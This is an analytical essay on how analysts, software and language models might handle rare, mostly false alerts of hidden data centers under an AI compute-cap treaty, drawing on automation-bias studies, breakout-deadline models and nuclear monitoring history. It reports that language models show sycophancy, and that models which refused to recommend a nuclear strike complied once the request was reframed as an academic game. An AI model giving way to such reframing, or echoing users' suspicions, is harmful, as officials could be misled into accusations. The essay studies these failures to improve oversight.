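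Analysts reluctant to accept the machine's alerts would report fewer innocent sites but also fewer hidden ones. If they dismissed 35 percent of the correct alerts in the worked example, State A would catch an average of 1.9 of the three hidden sites instead of 2.85.

The effect may reverse when nobody tells people whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, as members of a category become rarer, people begin to include things they would earlier have left out. An analyst who hasn't seen a convincing data center for months might start to count a cold store with a few extra cooling units as one. Treaty monitors would often work without feedback, since they may never learn what is inside a building. But Caruso and colleagues cite tests with blood cells and road hazards in which a lack of feedback removed the usual reluctance to report a target but did not reliably make people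 too ready to report one.

Telling analysts after every case whether the site was a data center could keep them from broadening what they count as one, but Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes searchers even more reluctant to report rare targets.

### A shorter list may bring back too much trust

An agency could run more automatic checks to remove most of the false alerts before its analysts see them. The remaining list would be short and a larger share of its alerts would be correct, so the analysts might start to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

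The danger would be greatest if State B was not cheating. In the most favorable version of the earlier example, the final list held an average of 2.3 real sites and 0.2 innocent ones. Analysts who practiced on such lists would learn that about 92 percent of alerts were correct. But if State B had no hidden sites, the same process would still leave at least one innocent building on the list in about 18 percent of searches. Every alert would then be false, and the analysts could not tell this from the list.

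Practice lists should therefore include many from countries that have no violations. Analysts need to know how often the software finds a strong candidate when there is no violation, and how often its strong candidates are real violations.

### Language models that draft the assessment

Intelligence agencies already use language models to summarize information. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* reports that a CIA system called OSIRIS does this with open-source material for analysts. A summary can cause both kinds of automation-bias error, because the analyst may accept a detail the model invented or fail to look for one it left out.

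*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that generative AI models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may spread when they share their work.

A language model could also put a probability on its conclusion. The model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its conclusions turn out to be true. For example, if it gives each of 100 buildings a 5 percent chance of containing covert compute, about five of them should contain it.

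When real sites are rare, a model can be well calibrated and still not help analysts decide which buildings to inspect. Suppose 1,003 alerts include three real sites, and a model gives every alert a 0.3 percent chance of being real. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the three real sites from the 1,000 false alarms.

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score:

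Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the site is real and 0 if it isn't, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every alert a 0.3 percent chance of being real scores 0.00298, and one that gives every alert a zero chance, which rules out cheating altogether, scores 0.00299. Both scores look excellent, so monitors would have to check separately whether a model gave real sites higher probabilities than innocent ones.

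Success in a forecasting tournament would also be weak evidence that a model could do this job. Tournaments such as those on the website Metaculus use questions whose answers will become known, so organizers can score every forecast and entrants can learn from their mistakes. But analysts may never find out what most suspected buildings are used for. A model could beat every human entrant at predicting elections and still be unable to tell a cold-storage warehouse from a data center, because the file may not contain the evidence it needs.

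Language models can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* reports on a Princeton study in which a sycophantic chatbot gave people false confidence and reinforced what they already believed. The study tested a popular chatbot with its default settings, so a system built for intelligence work might behave differently.

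Agreement from such a model is very weak evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the cold store is a data center and asks a language model whether the file supports his suspicion. If the model returns a yes for 90 percent of real data centers and 80 percent of innocent sites, a yes should raise his estimate only to 5.6 percent. If he wrongly believes the rate for innocent sites is only 10 percent, he will raise his estimate to 32 percent.

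Agencies could test for this quite easily. They could give a model the same file three times, with one user who suspects the building, one who thinks it is innocent and one who gives no opinion. If the model's probability changes with the user, it is partly repeating the user's view. An analyst who wants a useful answer should not mention her suspicion, and should ask for the best evidence that the building is what State B says it is.

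### What might help

The cadets' results suggest that training can help, but Horowitz and Kahn's survey is a reason for caution about short courses. People with a little background in AI switched more often than those with the least. A course that covered how the software works but gave little practice with its mistakes might make analysts overconfident. Like Erskine and Miller, Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks a human in the loop is not enough. She thinks armed forces are well placed to reduce automation bias because they can control both how they test a system and how they train its users.

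Patterson and Kunar cite earlier research in which people relied less on a detection system after learning that it was more fallible. In their own experiments, changing the message from "Cancer Present" to "Cancer Likely" made no significant difference to false alarms, so less certain wording may not be enough. An alert should probably state how often such alerts are correct. Telling analysts that "about 1 in 350 of these alerts is correct" would encourage them to check the alert, while "This system finds 95 percent of data centers" would encourage them to accept it.

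Explaining the AI's advice reduced algorithm aversion among the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*. That is useful when the advice is good, but Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. They favor designs that make users check the output. A box drawn around the supposed cooling towers would let an analyst do this, but a paragraph about why the site is suspicious might not.

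Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, when they searched each X-ray before seeing the machine's marks. Judging first doesn't stop everyone from deferring to wrong advice, since some participants in the aircraft experiments switched to it after giving their own answer.

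Treaty analysts could not search a million buildings before the software did. They could still examine a building without seeing its score, but they would know that the software had flagged it. Mixing in unflagged buildings would help hide this, but adding 100 to a list of 1,000 alerts would still leave analysts fairly sure that any given building had been flagged, and adding 1,000 would double their work.

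Patterson and Kunar write that having two people independently read each breast X-ray is standard practice in Britain and most other European countries, and is an effective way to detect cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this method against inserting test images that contain a known cancer. The test images did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

As with automatic checks, a second review prevents more false accusations if its errors are independent of the first review's. If a report needed two analysts' signatures and each analyst endorsed 8.3 percent of false alerts, about 7 of 1,000 false alerts would get through with independent errors. About 42 would get through if the second analyst endorsed half of the false alerts that the first had endorsed. The second analyst should therefore work from different evidence, without seeing the first one's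 conclusion.

### The missing experiment

Treaty monitors most need an experiment that tests working intelligence analysts on alerts that are almost always false. The closest existing research concerns nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are using nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues studied how people and algorithms perform together on visual searches based on safeguards work (*Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, 2021). A similar study for a compute cap should test analysts on hidden data centers and sites that resemble them.

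Keeping real sites rare would make the experiment take a lot of analysts' time. To include 30 real sites at a rate of 0.3 percent, the organizers would need about 10,000 alerts. One analyst would need about 20 years to review them at four hours each. A two-minute first look at each alert would take about 333 hours in total, or 11 hours for each of 30 analysts, and the average analyst would see only one real site. The organizers could then choose a smaller number of alerts for full investigations.

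The organizers should randomly divide the analysts into three groups. One would see the images without scores, another with scores, and a third with both scores and an assessment drafted by a language model. Some analysts should work from a long raw list of alerts and others from a short filtered one. The organizers should count how many false alerts each group endorsed, how many real sites it dismissed, and how often "consistent with a data center" became "probably a data center" in the final report.

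If the analysts were the only check after the software in the worked example, they would have to do much better than the cadets, who endorsed false alerts at a rate of 8.3 percent. If the analysts endorsed more than about 0.3 percent of false alerts, most of the sites they reported would be innocent.

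## What a short deadline does to an uncertain alert

A short deadline can lead a government to make an accusation on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak, because ignoring that evidence is more dangerous when there may be no second chance to catch a real violation. How often this would happen under a compute cap depends on how fast a hidden project could advance. Estimates of the time needed for a decisive breakthrough range from under a week to more than ten years, though they describe different kinds of cheating.

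### The action threshold

The earlier rule, that a response is worthwhile only above a certain probability of a violation, also applies to the choice between accusing State B over the cold store and ignoring the alert. If C is the harm from a false accusation and L is the harm from ignoring a real violation, the threshold is C / (C + L), which is 20 percent when L is 4 times C and 5 percent when L is 19 times C. In the earlier worked example, an alert had roughly a 10 percent chance of being right after an independent second check, so State A would ignore it in the first case and act on it in the second. About 22 buildings were left in that example, so a government that acted on all of them would accuse State B over about 20 innocent sites.

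L is the expected loss from ignoring the alert today, so it is smaller than the total harm from a hidden cluster if State A might still stop the cluster later. A short deadline raises L by reducing that later chance. Suppose a successful breakout would do State A 19 times as much harm as a false accusation, or 19C. If the breakout would take years, State A might have a 79 percent chance of catching the cluster later and stopping it. L would then be 21 percent of 19C, or about 4C. If the breakout would finish before the next search, State A would have no later chance to stop it, and L would be the full 19C.

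The rule assumes that an accusation would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold in the urgent case rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent. An accusation might take months to produce an inspection or sanctions, so it would do little against a very fast breakout. Leaders in a hurry might turn to sabotage or an air strike instead, which would do far more harm than an accusation if the building turned out to be a frozen-food warehouse.

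Officials may also weigh the harms differently than the rule does. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equally bad. An official who expects to be judged that way might demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, while an intelligence chief whose predecessor missed an attack might accept weaker evidence.

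Kahn and colleagues also give an example in which the confidence threshold may have mattered more than review time. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used to identify suspected combatants in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, more time alone would not have changed the results.

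### When waiting is worth it

State A could also wait for another check. This helps only if the check leaves enough time to respond:

time for the check + time for the response < time left before breakout

A 14-day check followed by a 30-day response would fit within a 60-day deadline with 16 days to spare. But if only 7 days were left, the check would finish a week after the deadline, so waiting for it would have the same effect as ignoring the alert.

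Waiting can be the best choice even when the threshold is very low. For the 10 percent alert, with L at 19 times C, accusing immediately has an expected cost of 0.9C and ignoring the alert costs 1.9C. Suppose another check would support the suspicion at 80 percent of real sites and 2 percent of innocent ones, and State A would accuse State B only if it did. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 19C + 0.90 × 0.02 × C = about 0.4C

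The first part comes from real hidden sites that the check wrongly clears, and the second from innocent sites that it fails to clear. Even if the check wrongly supported the suspicion at 30 percent of innocent sites, the loss from waiting would be about 0.65C, still less than the loss from accusing at once.

These figures assume that State A can finish the check in time. If a real violator has probability q of reaching breakout before State A can check and respond, the expected cost of waiting rises to about 0.4C + 1.5qC. Waiting remains better than accusing until q reaches about one-third. A minister who wants to act immediately on a 10 percent alert is therefore assuming that q is at least about one-third, and analysts can ask for the evidence for that.

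Some checks take longer because of what they would reveal. An article in War on the Rocks points out that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Limiting the exposure leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. State B might spend three weeks negotiating what visitors to the cold store may see, and State A would have to include those weeks in the time the check takes.

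### How quickly a hidden project could advance

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Under Plan A, the two governments would trace existing chips and move them to data centers that each side could audit. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, summarizes its supplement on covert projects. The forecasters think the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records. A state that hid the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.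 In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

According to a reply defending the plan under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the agreement. The reply gives about a 10 percent chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would dissolve or badly degrade by then.

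If these estimates are roughly right, State A would have time for almost any check. A false accusation would also do serious harm, because it could help bring about the collapse that the forecasters consider much more likely than a successful covert project. But the 10 percent estimate depends partly on the chance of detection, so a government can't treat it as a reason to ignore its alerts. *Additional Research for Plan A* also says that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

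A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argues that China would benefit from signing the agreement and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the agreement would still slow American progress. That incentive would make covert projects more common than their chance of success suggests, but no faster, so a correct alert would not necessarily be urgent.

Tom Davidson has a much shorter deadline in mind. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he objects that the plan would pause software progress around 2030 while letting total compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. This gives:

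speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

A hundredfold increase makes the explosion 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson warns that a secret project could have superintelligence "within a week" and that a few days of deliberation by its rivals could be fatal.

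Davidson and the AI Futures Project can both be right because they are describing different chips. Davidson's fast breakout needs the enormous compute that Plan A would allow in declared data centers, while the slow one uses the small share that a state has managed to hide. The same formula even gives a similar answer for the slow case. With 30 times less compute, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about 11 years. (This stretches the rule to much smaller amounts of compute and ignores anything the hidden project learns from published research.)

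The emergency Davidson describes would therefore probably begin at a declared site, where auditors and monitoring equipment are already in place, rather than in a cold store. But a minister who has heard that superintelligence might take a week could easily apply that deadline to every alert, including one about a 10-megawatt building that would need years.

A more efficient way to train AI could shorten the slow estimate. When someone raised this possibility in the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, another participant replied that sudden improvements seem to be rare with far less compute than the leading developers use. Another critic there expects superintelligence within a few years under Plan A because people would lose control of millions of legal AI systems. A search for hidden buildings would not prevent that loss of control.

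The deadline may also get shorter while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both sides freeze their AI capabilities but continue to add computing power. It calculates the time available to respond as:

response window = catch-up time − implementation delay

Catch-up time is how long a secret program would need to reach the frozen leader. A program that starts later has more compute, so it catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two sides hasn't changed. Officials who watched only that gap would overestimate how long they had. They might have three months to investigate an alert in the first year but only three weeks in the eighth. A cap that also stopped the total supply of chips from growing would avoid much of this problem.

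Officials also need to agree on what they mean by breakout. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it as the time a country would need to develop dangerous capabilities or carry out certain AI activities. The two can take very different amounts of time. A hidden cluster of just under 10,000 H100s could exceed the strictest proposed limit on a training run in a little over two days, but doing so would not by itself give a state a decisive capability. If officials used the two-day figure as the deadline, almost every check would look too slow.

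### A response without a human decision

Plan A would deter cheating by placing each country's data centers where its rival could destroy them. Davidson worries that leaders would hesitate, partly because carrying out the threat would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy. As a possible fix, he suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation.

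This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to correct a false alarm. Even if such a system had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 10 percent, and that mistake would start a war instead of a diplomatic dispute. Erskine and Miller discuss a similar possibility, automated self-defense, in which a state in effect lets a machine decide whether to start an armed conflict.

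Davidson's reason for suggesting automation also shows that governments might respond to a real emergency too late rather than too soon. When the response is extremely costly, C is very large, so under the rule leaders should demand strong evidence even if the danger is great.

### Who gets the time that software saves

Faster image analysis can leave more time to check an alert. Suppose a breakout would take 60 days from the first image, a response would take 30, and analysts need 20 days to work through the images by hand. They have 10 days left for checks. If software cuts the image work to one day, they have 29 days, enough for a 14-day check that wouldn't have fitted before.

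Frequent searches could also show roughly when a violation began. If State A does not know when a 60-day breakout started, any amount of time could remain, and the chance that it has the 44 days needed for the check and the response is only about 27 percent. If the software scored the building every week and first flagged it this week, any violation is probably no more than a week old, leaving at least 53 days. This estimate would be wrong if the cluster had already been running behind a good disguise and the software flagged it only after State B added another cooling unit.

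However, leaders may use the saved time to decide sooner. Kahn and colleagues describe how American forces have used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify military targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq War unit that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Kahn and colleagues don't say whether errors became more common, but US forces seem to have used much of the saved time to attack faster.

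Commanders in a war have good reasons to hurry, since a target may move or shoot back. Treaty monitors usually have fewer, though State B could move its chips if it learned of the suspicion. Politics can also create a deadline. A minister may want an answer before a newspaper publishes a leaked alert, or before a summit with State B in four days, even if a breakout would take years.

### Alarms with minutes to decide

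Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms under much shorter deadlines. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine might have taken 10 or less.

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario entered the live American missile warning system, and screens at several command centers showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked reports from satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and recognized the error within about six minutes. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, though he was not on board.

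On June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, the displays at different command centers didn't match, and the sensors showed no attack. Investigators found that a faulty computer chip in a communications device had put false missile counts into routine messages. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

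In both American cases, the sensor readings were correct and the error arose between the sensors and the screen. The officers found it by going back to the original data. Treaty analysts could also check the satellite image behind a score, which would expose a software fault or an image of the wrong building. This would do less to clear the cold store of suspicion, because the image would show real cooling towers.

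On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. By his later account, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars later showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Much of the public account comes from the recollections of Petrov and other former officers, so the details are less certain than in the American cases.

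Petrov reasoned from the base rate and from how he thought an attacker would behave. An analyst could similarly ask why State B would hide its chips in a cold store next to a naval base that foreign satellites already watch closely. But an adversary that expects this reasoning can choose an unlikely site, and Petrov might have been wrong about how a war would start.

By contrast, the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air 655 on July 3, 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a fighter descending toward them. The ship's two missiles killed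 all 290 people on the airliner.

Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the machine's correct identification under extreme stress. More precisely, the system supplied the correct altitude and code, but people still had to put them together. The ship had the evidence to correct the error, but nobody used it in time. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings, but the ship sent many of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The airliner's silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, just as State B's refusal to open the cold store would be weak evidence of a violation.

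Trusting the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes, but not in Petrov's bunker. In the alarms that ended well, someone compared the alert with other evidence or asked whether it made sense. But we can't tell from four famous cases how often people manage this, and we would view the 1979, 1980 and 1983 alarms very differently if they had failed.

Treaty monitors would have weeks or months instead of minutes, but that doesn't make their task easier in every respect. Radars detect real missiles within minutes, so operators can soon recognize a false warning. By contrast, more satellite passes won't show that a lookalike is innocent, so extra time helps only if State A uses it to obtain a different kind of evidence. Treaty monitors can, however, usually begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking State B a private question, just as bomber crews can start their engines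 without taking off.

### Crisis games with language models

Officials may also ask language models what to do about an alert. Researchers have started to test how these models behave in crises, mostly nuclear ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines leading models in simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers scenarios about escalation, arms control and non-proliferation.

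*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decisions. Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels up to 5 are diplomatic and economic, levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, level 9 publicly arms nuclear weapons and level 10 launches them. The researchers give nine models the same situation and vary only the language, so earlier choices can't explain a difference in round 10.

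The wording of the question also mattered. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model that declined to recommend a public accusation might likewise recommend one if an official described the case as an exercise. An agency should test its software with the wording its staff use, in every language they work in.

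We could learn little about false accusations from escalation rates in this game. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins, so the rules reward the most extreme move. Beta's actions are also known in the game, while State A's central problem is that it doesn't know whether State B has done anything wrong. A model could be very aggressive toward a known opponent and still be good at recognizing weak evidence against a suspect.

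### Separating urgency from belief

A simulation for treaty monitors would need to record participants' beliefs separately from their actions. If a shorter deadline makes officials accuse State B more often, they may simply be following the decision rule. Evidence of amplification would be a rise in their estimates of the probability of a violation.

The organizers could give officials the same file on a suspicious building and randomly tell them that a breakout would take either 7 or 180 days. Half of each group would also receive the software's assessment. Everyone would state the probability that the building contains covert compute, then choose to accuse, ignore or wait for a check that takes 14 days. Some files should describe real violations, so that officials couldn't do well just by dismissing every alert.

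Suppose the evidence warrants a 10 percent probability. If officials without software raised their estimate from 12 to 20 percent when the deadline was short, they would be treating urgency as evidence. A rise from 12 to 35 percent among officials with software would mean that the software made this mistake worse, while a rise from 11 to 13 percent would mean that it made the mistake smaller. If each person judged one innocent case, the organizers would need about 120 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting a fall in accusations from 30 to 15 percent of those cases.

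A second experiment should let officials choose when to decide, and measure how they use the time that software saves. If the software delivered its analysis 19 days earlier and officials spent most of those days on further checks, the result would support the optimists' case. If officials also made their accusations 19 days earlier, the faster analysis would have given State B no additional protection.

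## How existing treaty monitoring checks alarms before anyone is accused

Existing treaty monitors let software raise many alarms but reserve accusations for much later. At the nuclear test-ban organization's data center, analysts discard close to half of the events the software reports, and nuclear inspectors treat a discrepancy as a reason to ask questions. Both systems suggest that the rules for handling an alert matter a great deal. But they work with more distinctive signals than a search for hidden computing would have, and they can't stop a government from making an accusation on its own.

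### From ground motion to a reviewed list

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would forbid all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force because it lacks ratification by the United States, China, Russia and several other states. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with more than 300 stations that record ground motion, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles, and send the data to a center in Vienna.

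Graham and Le Bras describe how the center handles these signals in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*. Software picks out possible signals at each station and looks for groups that could have come from a single event. It produces lists of events one and a half, four and six hours behind real time. Analysts then work through the last list, deleting some events and correcting others, and search for events the software missed. After further quality checks, the center publishes its Reviewed Event Bulletin. An event normally needs good signals from at least three of the network's primary stations to be included.

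Between 2000 and 2020, analysts rejected about 43 percent of the events on the third automatic list. Some others went into a broader list but didn't meet the bulletin's stricter standard, so about half of the automatic events never reached the bulletin. The true share of false alarms is probably closer to 43 percent than to half, though some rejected events may have been real but too faint to confirm.

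The analysts also corrected the events they kept. They changed the arrival time of 47 percent of the signals in the bulletin's events and the wave type of 32 percent, and they had added 23 percent of the signals themselves. This is good evidence that professionals can keep correcting a machine for two decades, though it doesn't show how often their corrections were right.

An automatic event is also a much weaker claim than "possible data center", because it means only that something shook the ground. The bulletin listed 666,465 events over those years, and six of them, or about 1 in 111,000, were nuclear tests that North Korea announced, so nobody at the center would treat a new entry as a probable bomb. Many events happened too deep to be bombs, since nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometers down. One type of wave travels up from the source and bounces off the surface before reaching the station,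 and its delay shows how deep the source was.

Estimates of how many real events the software misses are less consistent. Graham and Le Bras report that analysts added about 17 percent to the bulletin, while *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) states that only about 60 percent of the bulletin's events began as automatic ones, so analysts added the other 40 percent. The two percentages may be based on different totals. If the 17 percent is a share of all events, including the rejected half, then analysts added about a third of the events in the final bulletin.

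### What NET-VISA changed

Many false events arise because the stations are far apart. According to *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), the software can combine unrelated signals from distant stations into an event that never happened. The usual process considers only the stations that detected something, although a station's failure to detect an event is also evidence. If a nearby station would record 90 percent of such events and it recorded nothing, the odds that the event is real fall to about a tenth of what they were.

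NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, takes into account which stations detected nothing. It estimates which set of events best explains all the data, allowing for noise that looks like a signal and for stations that miss a real one. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 percent fewer events than the center's older software. The center began using NET-VISA in regular operations on January 1, 2018, to help analysts find events missing from the automatic list.

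That is a large improvement in detection, but it doesn't show whether NET-VISA also reduced false events. After its introduction, analysts added proportionately more events to the broader list than to the bulletin. Graham and Le Bras suggest a possible reason but want more years of data to confirm it. In this role, a false suggestion takes some of an analyst's time but isn't passed on.

Missing evidence could help in a compute search too, for example when a building has no large grid connection and no generators.

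### When states read the same signals differently

Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organization that runs the network, member states decide whether an event violated the treaty, through an Executive Council of 51 members. The data center's technical staff only process and report the data. All member states get equal access to the raw and processed data and can ask for the methods the center used.

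A February 2026 dispute showed what this arrangement can and can't do. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on June 22, 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reported that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded 720 kilometers away in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion and thought China had set off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the blast. China called the accusation entirely unfounded.

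The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the international network, so the CTBTO had the same recording. On February 6, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the organization had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). On February 17, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. Floyd concluded that no one could confidently determine the cause from these data alone.

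Sharing the data narrowed the argument without settling it. Nobody disputed that the ground had moved, and other governments could examine the recordings instead of trusting Washington or Beijing. The organization had also publicly stated its detection limit, so readers could see that its failure to confirm a test was weak evidence that none had happened.

Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China*, a Spanish-language agency report, still changed Floyd's "seismic events" to "detonations", although it added that they were not necessarily nuclear. The new word excluded earthquakes, which are also seismic events. The report also quoted Floyd as saying that the treaty has ways to address disputed claims and smaller explosions, but that states can use them only once the treaty is in force.

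The organization is sometimes firmer. Rudaw reported that Floyd rejected persistent social media claims that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

### Accepted false alarms in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. At a plant that handles plutonium, for example, its inspectors compare what should be there with what they find:

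material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, even if nobody has diverted material, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. The agency therefore chooses a false alarm probability it will accept, usually 5 percent or less, and sets its alarm threshold to match. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold for a 5 percent probability is about 1.64 times the standard error of the result.

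Suppose the standard error is 2 kilograms and the alarm threshold is set to give a 5 percent false-alarm rate. An apparent loss of more than 3.3 kilograms would then trigger an alarm. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a loss of that size would trigger the alarm about 99 percent of the time. With a standard error of 5 kilograms, the threshold rises to 8.2 kilograms, and the chance of detecting the same loss falls to 48 percent. When the false-alarm rate is held at 5 percent, less precise measurements therefore lead to more missed violations.

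At that rate, 100 honest accounts would produce about five false alarms, which inspectors can investigate one by one. In the earlier search of a million buildings, the same 5 percent rate would produce 50,000. A compute treaty could use the IAEA's method more directly at declared data centers, where inspectors can count chips and chips have serial numbers. A gap of 200 chips could still come from a clerical error or an unrecorded repair, but not from imprecise scales.

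After an alarm, inspectors try to rule out innocent explanations by looking for mistakes in the records, questioning the operator and repeating measurements. The agency sometimes has the plant redo its whole inventory, which is slow and expensive, according to Baker and colleagues, who cite an IAEA publication. If the agency can't resolve a serious problem, it reports to its 35-state Board of Governors, which decides what to do.

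These accounts cover only declared material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the agency's older inspection system repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Later rules made it much easier for inspectors to visit suspected sites, often after tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, but a major failure here means a missed violation, so the finding doesn't measure how often these systems put an innocent state under suspicion.

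The IAEA has had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001. Göttsche and Glaser (2021) write in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* that satellite images can help plan inspections, check whether a state's declarations are complete and investigate alleged violations. They describe software that flags a change at a known nuclear site and passes it to an analyst. If a new building appeared, the agency could ask the state about it or add it to the next visit. Checking a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one, as with the data centers in Ajman and Memphis.

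### A cotton mill and a hotel

Nuclear analysts have also had trouble with civilian buildings that resemble nuclear facilities. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a plant in northeast Syria that was allegedly under international scrutiny as a possible secret uranium enrichment facility. The plant was a cotton-spinning mill, as researchers argued using photographs from social media and a 3D model of the building. A German journalist also interviewed the chief engineer who had built it.

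In another case Pabian describes, analysts could have mistaken the foundation of a hotel near Shiraz, Iran, for a reactor under construction. The foundation was deep and circular, like an early stage of a reactor that Iran had built at Arak, and Iran had told the IAEA that it would build a research reactor at Shiraz. Photographs from the ground and construction websites showed that the foundation was for a round, 30-story hotel next to a shopping mall, and older satellite images showed an amusement park on the site. Pabian doesn't report that any government accused Iran over the hotel.

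Information about who had built the two buildings and why cleared them, and a sharper satellite image would not have done so. But these cases were solved, and a list of corrected errors leaves out buildings that are still under suspicion. Outsiders could also see the photographs and talk to the engineer, whereas a cold store that supplies a naval base may have no photographs online and an engineer who isn't allowed to talk.

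An ordinary appearance doesn't prove innocence either. Syria hid a reactor at Al Kibar behind a false facade that made it look like one of the old Byzantine forts along the Euphrates. Iraq buried about 1.5 kilometers of power lines at its Tarmiya enrichment plant, so an analyst could have wrongly cleared a building because she saw no power lines.

Pabian wants analysts to seek peer review and to mark each conclusion as "suspect", "possible" or "probable", in rising order of confidence. He warns that readers will take an unmarked conclusion as certain. Adding the labels takes little effort, but they help only if everyone who rewrites the assessment keeps them.

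### How a search for covert compute differs

| | Nuclear test ban | Nuclear safeguards | Search for covert compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How distinctive is the signal? | Very, for large explosions; much less below about 500 tonnes | Very, for nuclear material; much less for buildings seen from above | Not very, since many sites give off heat and use a lot of power |
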